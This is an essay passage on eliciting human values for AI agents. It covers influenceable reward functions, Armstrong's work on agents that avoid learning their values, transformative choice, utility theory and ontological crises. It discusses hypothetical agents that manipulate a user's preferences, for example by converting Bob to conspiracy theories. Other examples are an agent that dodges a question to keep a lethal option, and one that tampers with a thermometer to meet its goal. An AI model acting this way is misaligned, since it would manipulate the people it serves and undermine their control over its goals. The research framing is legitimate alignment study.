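Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study these problems in a formal model. They start from a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the world from one state to another and a reward function scores the step. They add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an action. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action *a* can change θ as well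 as the state *s*, with probability

P(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The village and the city are an example. In the model, the agent knows all these reward functions and how they change, so the ambiguity would remain even with perfect information.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the agent shows him some anyway, he rates the first step −100, but he becomes a believer and rates every later step 100. After three steps the total is +100, so an agent that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average rating is higher after the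 change than it could be without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. For the man in the village, planning five years ahead is enough.

Planning only one step ahead is also risky. A short-sighted agent chooses clickbait, which gets a click immediately but disappoints the reader later, while an agent that plans further ahead may not.

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, but he then hates being one. If the agent still serves his original ambition, it will keep him writing, even though he now rates each step of writing at −10.

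Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what the agent should maximise. The third column below applies each rule to ten years of the village man's life, assuming that he would stay where he is and keep the same tastes if the agent did nothing.

| Rule | Ratings that count | Village or city? | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | City, 112 to 100 | Converts Bob |
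| Final reward | Those he has at the end | City, 120 to 100 | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation pays |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Village, 100 to 40 | Locks in early preferences, and keeps Derek writing |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at each moment without the agent | Village, 100 to 40 | Can't help him improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
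| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Village, because moving would alter them | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for the next step only | Village, 10 to 4 | Chooses clickbait, and can't carry out long plans |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
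| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Village, because his present self objects to moving | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. The agent may do only what every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction. Among those options, it picks one where no other option would be better for one self without being worse for another. Suppose the man's present self rates village life 10 and his city self rates it 2. A fast train to the city would raise those ratings to 11 and 5, so both selves approve of it. Moving to the city would give 4 and 12, so the present self vetoes it.

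Only the real-time and final rules are certain to choose the city here, and they would choose it even if the agent had to hypnotise him to get the rating of 12. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time rule, and that chatbots trained on people's judgements of finished answers resemble the final rule. The second resemblance may help to explain why chatbots flatter their users.

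Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a cautious agent that often does nothing or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

### Which changes are legitimate?

A welcome change and manipulation can produce the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. A child might rate the first piano lesson −100 and every later one 100, but few people would call the teacher manipulative. The elicitor therefore needs a normative assumption about which preference changes are acceptable, as well as one about which actions are mistakes.

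An elicitor could judge a change by its cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of moral preferences that shift over time, suggests that an AI should follow someone's later decisions if they reflect well-formed preferences. The AI might ignore a change if the person was no longer considering all the information. An elicitor with a complete model of the person's brain could find the cause of each change, but would still have to decide which causes are good.

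Kanwal and Tran accept that an agent will influence the person, and propose five constraints to limit how. The agent should avoid causing lasting conflict between the person's wants and deeper values. The person should endorse the result at the end. The agent should not move their preferences too far from a baseline, and should not make their factual errors worse. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

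They also criticise ParetoUD for being so conservative that it would often recommend inaction, which they say always satisfies the rule. This slightly overstates the problem, because inaction fails its second part whenever every self prefers something else, such as the train.

Endorsement at the end is not enough by itself, because Bob the believer is glad that the agent converted him. The limit on influence has to protect the earlier Bob. To define it, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

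Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θ_*t*], E_π₀[θ_*t*])

Here *d* is a measure of distance. They cap Δ(*t*) at every step and cap its sum over time. They intend the first cap to limit the speed of change, but Δ(*t*) is the total distance from the baseline at time *t*, so the cap limits how far the person can change, however slowly. The village man's preference for the village goes from +6 to −10, a distance of 16. A cap of 10 would forbid the move even if his tastes took thirty years to change. The sum keeps growing for as long as he stays changed, so it penalises a lasting change more than one that wears off.

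Kanwal and Tran's framework makes the choice of caps, distance and baseline explicit, but they leave that choice open. In education, they suggest comparing the agent with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences involve addiction.

### Learning without steering

An agent that acts while still learning someone's values may have a reason to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that assigns a 50% probability to baking cakes being right and 50% to killing people being right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

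If it has no idea what the answer will be, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, because it will do whichever turns out to be right. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks. If it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and kills three people.

Armstrong's remedy has two parts. The agent has to judge its later actions by the values it will have learned by then. If it judged them by today's even odds, asking would be worth only 1 even when the answer was uncertain. It also has to satisfy a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. Write P(*C*(*u*)) for the agent's probability that *u* is the correct utility function. For every *u*, every action *a* and every fact *h*,

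E[P(*C*(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*) | *h*)

This means no action changes what the agent expects to believe about values. An answer can still move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent can't predict which. If it knows that the answer will be "cake", it must already believe that cake is the right answer, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

The condition has to hold given any fact, because a statement that mixes facts and values could otherwise satisfy it and still give the agent a reason to avoid hearing the statement. Suppose the agent can make three of either cakes or deaths but only one of the other, and will learn which it can make three of before it acts. Someone is about to tell it that the right option is the one it can make only one of. The probability that cakes are right would stay at 50%, but the agent's expected value would fall from 1.5 to 1, so it would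 avoid the message.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of behaviour in a simulation. An agent could ask its mother or its father whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. When both would say "doctor", it asked neither and went for the money. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. It received a reward of 9.5, but would have received 9.9 by going straight to the money.

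They also show that keeping the overall odds fixed is too weak a requirement. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent's goal is to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal, so that it wants the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting White to win is one half either way, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's condition excludes this trick because, once we assume the coin lands heads, reversing the goal changes which side the agent wants to win.

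The condition assumes there is a correct utility function to learn. If the man's tastes really change, an agent that moved him to the city is not mistaken about what he wants now. The condition is useful only if the agent's target is something its actions can't affect, such as his ratings on a particular day. If the target is whatever he wants at the end, an agent that predictably changes his tastes violates the condition.

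Armstrong's second design lets the agent switch from one utility function *u* to another, *v*, without having any reason to cause or prevent the switch. After switching, it maximises

*v* − E(*v* | switch) + E(*u* | no switch)

Suppose the agent expects 10 from the village if the man's tastes stay the same and 12 from the city if they change. After the switch, its expected total is 12 − 12 + 10 = 10, the same as without it, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent the switch. But it also has no reason to prepare for it. While the man still prefers the village, the agent would sacrifice all his future happiness in the city for a slightly better village garden.

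### Which self should decide?

Philosophers have asked the same question about people who make their own decisions. In the post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Richard Pettigrew describes spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour remaining childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. Emigrating raises the same difficulty.

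The simplest answer is to follow the preferences of the present self, who is making the choice. Those preferences may include concern for later selves. One commenter on Dai's post observed that many people alive now care about those who will exist later, and people can care about their own later selves in the same way. But a later self then counts only as much as the present self cares about it. If a twenty-year-old doesn't care about being old, this view gives them no reason to save for a pension.

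In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers three other ways to keep a single utility function. The first denies that utilities change. For example, the man might always have wanted a life that suited him, and only what suits him has changed. The second adds higher-order utilities, which rate having one set of tastes or another. The third assumes that one utility function is the true one. Pettigrew rejects all three and treats a person as a collective of selves with different values.

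The collective decides using the person's present beliefs and a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. Pettigrew adds that the selves should rate states described in enough detail to include everything any of them cares about. Complete futures meet this requirement.

The result depends on the weights and on which selves belong to the collective. If the man's present self has weight *w* and his city self 1 − *w*, the village scores 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) and the city 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*), so he should move if *w* is below 5/8. If only the selves who would exist in a future count towards its score, staying scores 10 whatever the weights, and he should move only if *w* is below 1/4. With equal weights, he should move under the first method and stay under the second. If past selves also count, a man who longed at the age of ten to be a sailor would have to give that wish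 some weight.

Weighting seems fairer than letting one self decide, but it doesn't remove the agent's incentive to change the person. If the agent could make the man's city self rate the city 100 instead of 12, the first method would favor moving at any *w* below about 0.94. Putting the selves on a common scale might prevent this, but it would require the same sort of choice as comparing different people.

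Pettigrew has also applied his account to nudges, which steer people's decisions without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person later thinks it was legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that the person may approve only because the nudge changed their values, so Pettigrew looks for a test based on the combined utilities of the person's selves.

### Choices that create their own judges

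The city self's rating is available only because the elicitor has perfect foresight. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that people can't work out such ratings for themselves, because nobody knows what being a parent is like before becoming one. Paul also argues that people who decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them are not deciding rationally, whichever way they choose.

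Asking people who have already made the choice doesn't solve the problem. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a person who has a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All the person's friends and relatives have already become vampires and say it is amazing. But they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires, which may differ from those of the human who is deciding.

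In an overview of the debate, Villiger distinguishes two effects of such experiences. People learn something they could not have learned otherwise, and their point of view changes radically. Exact foresight helps only with the first. The elicitor can tell the man that he will rate city life 12, even if he can't imagine why, but that rating still comes from the point of view he would acquire by moving.

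Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. This is plausible in easy cases, since someone who has never broken a leg can still be confident that they wouldn't enjoy it. The reply answers the argument from ignorance better than it answers the worry about changed values. Chang goes further in *Transformative Choices*, arguing that standard theories of rational choice have no special difficulty with choices in which a later event, such as an experience, transforms the person. She separates these from choices in which the act of choosing transforms the person, as committing oneself to a cause might. In those cases, the elicitor could predict the new preference but could not treat it as one the person had all along.

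Paul thinks such decisions can be rational, because someone can choose a new experience to discover what it is like or who they will become. The man could move to the city for that reason, and an elicitor could include his curiosity among his present preferences.

Some transformations have no obvious starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, which can begin with a smile at a new acquaintance and continue with coffee and then dinner. None of these steps is transformative by itself. An agent could change someone just as gradually, and there might be no clear moment when it should have asked permission.

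### Taking a snapshot

The elicitor could study the person as they are at one moment and ignore what they want later. Most of the idealised methods would still work, because a lookup table or a model of a brain can describe someone at a particular time, and the proposals for unlimited reflection also start from the person at some point in their life. The table even includes the ratings the man would give after ten years in the city, but the elicitor would give them no authority unless the man does so now.

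A snapshot also stops the agent from influencing its own target. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent that has to follow what somebody wrote an hour ago can't change its instructions, but one that has to follow what the envelope will contain in an hour can write them itself. They also consider telling the agent to follow what somebody would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched it on. The agent can't influence that either, because a note it writes now is no evidence of what the person would otherwise have written.

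However, the elicitor has to choose when to take the snapshot. One commenter on Dai's post had a friend who, while addicted to heroin, realised that he was failing out of school and slowly dying, but didn't care as long as he had the drug. A snapshot from before the addiction would serve him better, but the elicitor can't choose that date without first deciding which of his selves to trust. Letting the addicted self reflect might help, though the reflection could change him too. The commenter also thought that locking in people's current preferences would leave no room for growth.

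Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it, so the designers must decide a lot in advance. The last envelope is a compromise because its contents can reflect changes that would have happened without the agent. But it leaves out anything the person learns with the agent's help. If the agent teaches the man Russian and he comes to love Russian novels, it will still act on the preferences he would have had without its lessons.

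The man may want room to change his mind, and a snapshot of his preferences can include that wish. Because he rates complete futures, he can rate a future in the city 4 if somebody talks him into moving and 11 if he comes to want it by himself. The agent would then need a definition of "by himself" that it couldn't get around, for example by leaving a train timetable on his kitchen table every morning. The definition would also come from the man as he is today, so the agent will still enforce it if he thinks at sixty that it was too strict.

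## When futures cannot be predicted exactly

If the elicitor can't predict exactly what will follow from an action, the action is a lottery, with several possible futures and a probability for each. A ranking of the futures was enough when foresight was exact, but it doesn't settle choices between lotteries. Suppose, as before, that the person assigns a utility of 0 to nothing, 1,000 to $1 million and 1,500 to $3 million. A coin toss between $3 million and nothing has an average utility of 750, so they should prefer a sure $1 million. Someone who instead assigns 3,000 to $3 million has the same ranking, but the toss has an average utility of 1,500 for them, so they should choose the toss.

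The elicitor therefore needs a cardinal utility function, which records the relative sizes of the gaps between futures as well as their order.

### Four axioms and a theorem

One way to measure the gaps is to ask the person about lotteries. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this works if the person's preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

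- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, as they could any two futures.
- Transitivity: the earlier condition on rankings of futures also holds for lotteries.
- Independence: mixing the same further possibility into two lotteries doesn't change which one the person prefers. In crazy88's example, someone who prefers an apple to an orange also prefers a 55% chance of an apple to a 55% chance of an orange, if they get cholera otherwise in both cases.
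- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which they are indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with probability *p* of A and 1 − *p* of C. If A is $1 million, B is no change and C is death, *p* may be as high as 0.999999.

If the person's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each future's utility multiplied by its probability. Any other function that does this has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. Utility is like temperature in this respect. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but the ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

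The proof is easiest to follow if the best future has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. By continuity, every future in between is as good as some lottery between the best and worst futures. By independence, the elicitor can replace a future with its equivalent lottery inside any larger lottery. For example, a lottery might give even odds of two futures, one equivalent to a 70% chance of the best future and the other to a 20% chance, with the worst future otherwise. After the replacement, the lottery gives a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45% chance of the best future. The elicitor can reduce every lottery to a single percentage this way, and independence implies that the person prefers the lottery with the higher percentage.

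With 1,000 futures, 998 measurements determine the person's preferences between every possible lottery, including those nobody has asked about. For an elicitor, this weakens the objection that the theorem gives no guidance because a person who can state their preferences between lotteries already knows which one to choose.

### The standard gamble

The proof leads to a method of measurement called the standard gamble. Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Nora, both rank a future as a singer first, teaching music second and office work last. Set the utility of singing at 1 and office work at 0 for each sister. Ruth is indifferent between teaching for certain and a 70% chance of becoming a singer, with office work otherwise, so teaching has a utility of 0.7 for her. Nora is indifferent when the chance is 30%, so teaching has a utility of 0.3 for her.

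Both sisters can then leave teaching for an opera school, where half the students become singers and half end up in an office. Enrolling has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them, so Ruth should keep teaching and Nora should enrol. An elicitor who knew only their rankings would have to give them the same advice.

People often find it hard to name the exact chance that would make them indifferent, so the elicitor can ask them to make a series of choices instead. If Ruth prefers teaching to a 50% chance of singing, the elicitor next offers a 75% chance, and each answer halves the remaining range. Seven questions locate the chance to within one percentage point.

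Ruth's 0.7 describes how she chooses between lotteries. It doesn't mean she would be 70% as happy teaching as singing. She might enjoy teaching no more than Nora does but dislike risk.

### When gambles give conflicting answers

The standard gamble works only if people's answers satisfy the axioms, and in experiments they often don't. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In the version crazy88 gives, people first choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. They then choose between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. Many people take the certain $24,000 first and then the 33% chance of $27,000.

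No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

*u*(24,000) > (33/34) × *u*(27,000)

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × *u*(24,000) > 0.33 × *u*(27,000), the opposite of what the second choice implies. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) treat Allais's example as a challenge to the principle that people value a lottery in direct proportion to its probabilities.

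Two versions of the gamble method can also give different results for the same person. In the probability method, the person is given a certain outcome and states what probability would make a gamble equally good. In the certainty method, they are given the gamble and state what certain outcome would be equally good. If someone says under the first method that a 50% chance of $200 is as good as $80, they should answer $80 when given that gamble under the second. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) reports serious inconsistencies in people's answers to linked questions of this type in all four of its experiments.

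Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, show how large the differences can be. They asked 65 economics students about living for 24 years with moderate pain and anxiety and some difficulty walking and washing. On their scale, 24 healthy years had a utility of 1 and death 0.

| Method | Question | Median answer | Utility of the poor health |
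|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | What chance of 24 healthy years, with death otherwise, is as good as 24 years in poor health? | 68% | 0.68 |
| Certainty | How many years in poor health are as good as the gamble you named before? | 27 years, though a consistent answer is 24 | About 0.60, if every year counts equally |
| Two gambles | What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in poor health, with death otherwise in both? | 17% | 0.17/0.35, or about 0.49 |

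Suppose a patient in this state of health can have an operation with a 55% chance of a full cure and a 45% chance of death. The patient should refuse the operation according to the first two figures, but have it according to the third.

### Correcting the answers

Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the question can shift that point. When Ruth is asked for a probability, she thinks of teaching as something she already has. Office work then feels like a loss, so she demands a high chance of success to make up for it.

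In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed correcting people's answers for two biases. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. The paper uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's psychological account of risky choice, to infer people's utilities from their answers, and then uses expected utility to advise them.

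Let *w*⁺ be the weight a person gives to the chance of a gain, *w*⁻ the weight they give to the chance of a loss, and λ the extra importance of losses. If Ruth is indifferent at probability *p*, the gain from teaching up to singing balances the loss from teaching down to office work:

*w*⁺(*p*) × (1 − *u*) = λ × *w*⁻(1 − *p*) × *u*

so that

*u* = *w*⁺(*p*) / (*w*⁺(*p*) + λ*w*⁻(1 − *p*))

Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25. Under their weighting formulas, a 70% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.53, and a 30% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.33. Ruth's corrected utility for teaching is then 0.53/(0.53 + 2.25 × 0.33), or about 0.42. That is below 0.5, so after the correction she should go to the opera school.

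Ruth's utility is about 0.53 if her reference point was office work, which makes every outcome a gain or no change, and about 0.67 if it was singing, which makes every outcome a loss or no change. In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) favour the first correction, which treats the gamble as a mixture of gain and loss, because the question holds the certain outcome fixed. They acknowledge that little is known about how people choose a reference point.

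The correction removed the disagreement between the probability and certainty methods in Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's own experiment. It worked less well in the 2005 study, which compared five methods in pairs, for two states of health and three lengths of life. Under expected utility, six to nine of the ten pairs disagreed significantly, depending on the case. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, four to seven still did. Figures fitted to the students' own answers reduced this to one to four, but no theory explained all the answers.

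*The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble* (Oliver, 2003) tested the corrections by changing the worst outcome. Suppose someone gives a utility of 1 to living for 40 more healthy years, 0.90 to 20 years, 0.75 to 10 years and 0 to immediate death. They should then be indifferent between 20 years for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of 40 years and a 40% chance of 10, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90. Oliver's thirty respondents tended to demand a higher chance of the better outcome than their other answers implied, and three of seven comparisons were significantly inconsistent. The full correction left three inconsistent, but correcting only for the greater weight of losses left one. That simpler correction would put Ruth's utility for teaching at 0.7/(0.7 + 2.25 × 0.3), or about 0.51, which narrowly favours staying.

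Harrison and Swarthout have broader doubts. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, they found that the later version of prospect theory explained their experimental data poorly. The evidence that gambles distort people's answers seems much stronger than the evidence for any particular correction. An elicitor with the complete lookup table would know Ruth's answer to every version of the question, but would still need a normative assumption about which answers to correct. Her strong reaction to losses could be a bias, or she could care a great deal about keeping what she has.

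### Should the axioms overrule the person?

The statistician Leonard Savage thought that the independence axiom is correct and that people who make the Allais choices are mistaken. But many people who have thought hard about the example still consider both choices reasonable. If they still do after unlimited reflection, an elicitor who corrects them is imposing a standard they reject.

The usual reply extends the argument against circular preferences to the other axioms. Suppose someone with the Allais preferences holds a ticket for the 34% chance of $24,000. They pay a dollar to swap it for the 33% chance of $27,000. The organiser then holds the draw in two stages. The first gives a 34% chance of reaching the second, where the ticket has a 33/34 chance of winning. If the person reaches the second stage, they pay another dollar to swap the ticket for a certain $24,000. They now have what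 their original ticket would have given them, minus two dollars. Otherwise, they win nothing, as they would have with the original ticket, and are one dollar poorer.

Someone who sees this coming can refuse the first exchange, or make it and then keep the second ticket as planned. The argument that incomplete preferences lead to losses has a similar answer. crazy88 cites Mandler's result that a person with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses if they take their earlier choices into account.

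Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, defends completeness and transitivity because preferences without them can't be used to choose a most preferred outcome. That defence doesn't extend to independence, because someone with the Allais preferences can still say which lottery they like best.

People who doubt continuity because they say no prize would justify the smallest risk of death probably still cross busy roads to buy a newspaper, and so accept a small risk of death for a minor gain.

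Describing futures completely allows a different defence of the Allais choices. Someone who wins nothing after turning down a certain $24,000 may bitterly regret it, whereas someone who loses a long shot does not. If the description of each future includes the regret, the two ways of winning nothing are different outcomes and the choices no longer conflict. This seems right for someone who really cares about the regret. But an elicitor who always accepts this explanation can make any choices fit the axioms by giving each lottery its own outcomes, and so will never find a mistake in the person's choices.

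Even people who accept the axioms may dislike what they imply about extreme prizes. In one game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes *n* tosses. The chance of that prize is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. An agent maximising expected utility should give up any finite amount of utility to play, although half the time it wins only 2 units. The game can't arise if the best future has a utility of 1, because no prize can be worth more, but it might if the person could always imagine something better.

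The theorem applies only to people who satisfy the axioms, so an elicitor can use the axioms as a test of whether a cardinal utility function exists. Changing someone's answers until they pass the test needs a further justification. The threat of losing a few dollars seems too weak a justification when the person can avoid the loss by planning ahead.

### Confusing what people believe with what they want

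In the standard gamble, the elicitor states the probabilities and the person accepts them. In ordinary life, people act on their own estimates of the probabilities, so an observer has to infer both those estimates and their utilities.

Suppose a woman has room in her bag for an umbrella or a pair of sunglasses, and she takes the umbrella. She may think rain and sun equally likely, but value an umbrella in the rain at 2 and sunglasses in the sun at 1. The umbrella then has an expected utility of 1 and the sunglasses 0.5. Or she may think rain twice as likely as sun and value both at 1, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. Under both explanations the umbrella has twice the expected utility of the sunglasses, so she makes the same choice. Her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, so an observer can double the probability of rain relative to sun, halve the value of the umbrella,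 and still predict the same behaviour.

The difference matters when a helper has a better forecast. If the chance of rain is really 40%, the first woman should still take the umbrella, which is worth 0.8 to her, compared with 0.6 for the sunglasses. The second should take the sunglasses, which are worth 0.6 to her, compared with 0.4 for the umbrella.

In 1954 Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices. To separate them, he assumed that a prize has the same value whatever else happens. The elicitor can then offer the woman £10 if it rains or £10 if it is sunny. If she chooses the rain bet, she must think rain more likely, because £10 is worth the same to her in both cases. Savage also assumed that she would make the same choice if the prize were £20.

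These assumptions can fail even for someone who always prefers more money to less. A farmer may find £1,000 three times as valuable in a drought, when he can't pay his bills. If he can bet on or against a drought to win £1,000, he will then bet on it whenever he thinks its probability is above 25%, and an elicitor using Savage's method will conclude that he considers a drought more likely than not.

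The problem is worse with complete futures, because the weather is part of the outcome. "£10 on a rainy day" and "£10 on a sunny day" are different complete futures, so the elicitor cannot offer the same prize in both kinds of weather. The elicitor can avoid this by using dice or coins with odds that the person accepts. An elicitor with a complete model of the person's brain could also look for their beliefs directly, as Ku's program does.

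Some people's choices fit no set of probabilities. In the Ellsberg paradox, an urn contains 30 yellow balls and 60 that are red or blue in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn from the urn, many people would rather bet on yellow than on red, which makes sense only if they think the chance of blue is above one third. But they would also rather bet on "red or blue" than on "yellow or blue", which makes sense only if they think the chance of blue is below one third. They seem to prefer bets with known odds. Savage thought this was also a mistake. If he was wrong, an elicitor who finds the best-fitting probabilities and utilities will leave out something the person cares about.

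An elicitor with no evidence about the odds might treat every possibility as equally likely. The probabilities then depend on how the elicitor divides the possibilities. Rain has a probability of 1/2 if the alternatives are rain and no rain, and 2/3 if they are heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain.

### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Exact foresight is easiest to imagine for an elicitor outside the world. An elicitor inside the world would also have to predict itself. If its memory can hold 1,000 symbols and the rest of the world contains a million, a full record of the world would need 1,001,000 symbols, which wouldn't fit in its memory. Regular patterns would allow a shorter record, but the elicitor couldn't count on finding enough of them. Speed is also a problem, because to work out what it will conclude tomorrow, the elicitor would generally have to do tomorrow's thinking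 today, along with its other work.

Unlimited memory and speed would solve these problems, but a prediction could still fail if the person learns of it. Suppose the woman who might take a job by the sea has decided to do the opposite of whatever the elicitor announces. If it announces that she will take the job, she stays at home. The elicitor may be able to predict her perfectly as long as it says nothing, but it can't announce a correct prediction. Keeping quiet may not be enough, because she could also learn the prediction from what the elicitor does, for example if it buys her a train ticket.

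An agent that acts on the person's utility function also has difficulty predicting the results of its own choices, because those results include its later actions, which depend on predictions it hasn't made yet. Other agents may be trying to predict it at the same time. Hibbard proposes giving such agents a model of themselves, which he argues can also help them avoid being predicted by others. He thinks it is difficult to prove that an AI system will behave ethically, and suggests estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible.

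So even with an unlimited computer, an elicitor inside the world will have to treat some futures as lotteries, and to compare them it will need to know the size of the gaps between the person's utilities.

### When a better theory leaves out what the person wanted

An elicitor can also be wrong about what kinds of things exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model of the world may not include atoms, so it could no longer tell which states of the world meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

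An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about what it observes, since a new theory doesn't change its thermometer readings. But such an agent could get the readings it wants by tampering with the thermometer. People also care about more than their observations. Someone who wants their friends to be happy wouldn't be satisfied with a convincing film of them smiling.

de Blanc's solution is to translate the old utility function into the new theory. A map φ assigns each state in the new theory a set of probabilities over states in the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map in the other direction and tests how well each theory can stand in for the other. For example, the agent translates a new state into the old theory, predicts the effect of an action there and translates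 the result back. The answer should be close to what the new theory predicts directly. Both theories should also agree on what the agent will see. The best pair of maps is the one with the smallest total disagreement.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, but then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times, and the best map matched the new ends with the old ends, and the new second and fourth places with the old second and third. It split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end.

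The same map gives a less convincing answer for other goals. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in the second place from the left. After the translation, the new second place is worth 1 and the new middle place about 0.5. Valuing the middle place at about 0.5 might be reasonable if the agent wanted to be roughly a third of the way along, but not if it wanted to look out of a window that is only in the second place. The map gives the same values in both cases, because it uses only the structure of the two theories.

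Repeated translation also blurs the goal. If the agent went back to the four-place theory, de Blanc's maps would give the second place a value of about 0.85 and the third about 0.14, instead of 1 and 0. An elicitor who started with the right theory would need to translate the person's preferences only once, but one still learning physics might have to do it many times.

de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of theories and takes too much computing for large ones. Unlimited computing would remove the second limitation, but it would not show that the smallest disagreement between two theories is the right test of whether a preference has survived.

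He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes. Suppose a man wants to be buried beside his wife so that their souls can stay together, but the elicitor's theory contains no souls. On learning this, he might stop caring where he is buried, or he might still want the same grave as a sign of their marriage. His reaction may also depend on how he hears the news.

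## When there is more than one person

Suppose an elicitor has found utility functions for two people, Ann and Bob, and an agent must choose one of three futures, X, Y or Z, for them both. Ann rates X, Y and Z at 1, 0.6 and 0, and Bob rates them at 0, 0.6 and 1. If the agent adds the ratings, Y has the highest total at 1.2, while X and Z each total 1.

Multiplying Ann's ratings by 3 changes nothing about her preferences, but the totals become 3 for X, 2.4 for Y and 1 for Z, so the agent picks X, which Bob likes least. The choice depends only on the unit of Ann's scale, not its zero point, because adding 5 to each of her ratings would raise every total by 5.

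If the agent multiplies Ann's ratings by *w* before adding Bob's, the totals are *w* for X, 0.6*w* + 0.6 for Y and 1 for Z. Y wins when *w* is between 2/3 and 3/2, X wins above that range and Z wins below it. Neither Ann's nor Bob's preferences determine *w*, so the agent has to choose it, which it would not have to do if it served only one person.

Even with exact foresight, the agent needs to know how Ann's gain compares with Bob's loss, so rankings are no longer sufficient, as they were for one person. If Ann and Bob each rated Y at 0.1 instead of 0.6, their rankings would be the same as before, but equal weights would favour X or Z instead of Y.

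### Combining rankings

An agent could try to avoid weights by using only the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied procedures of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists his conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people have.
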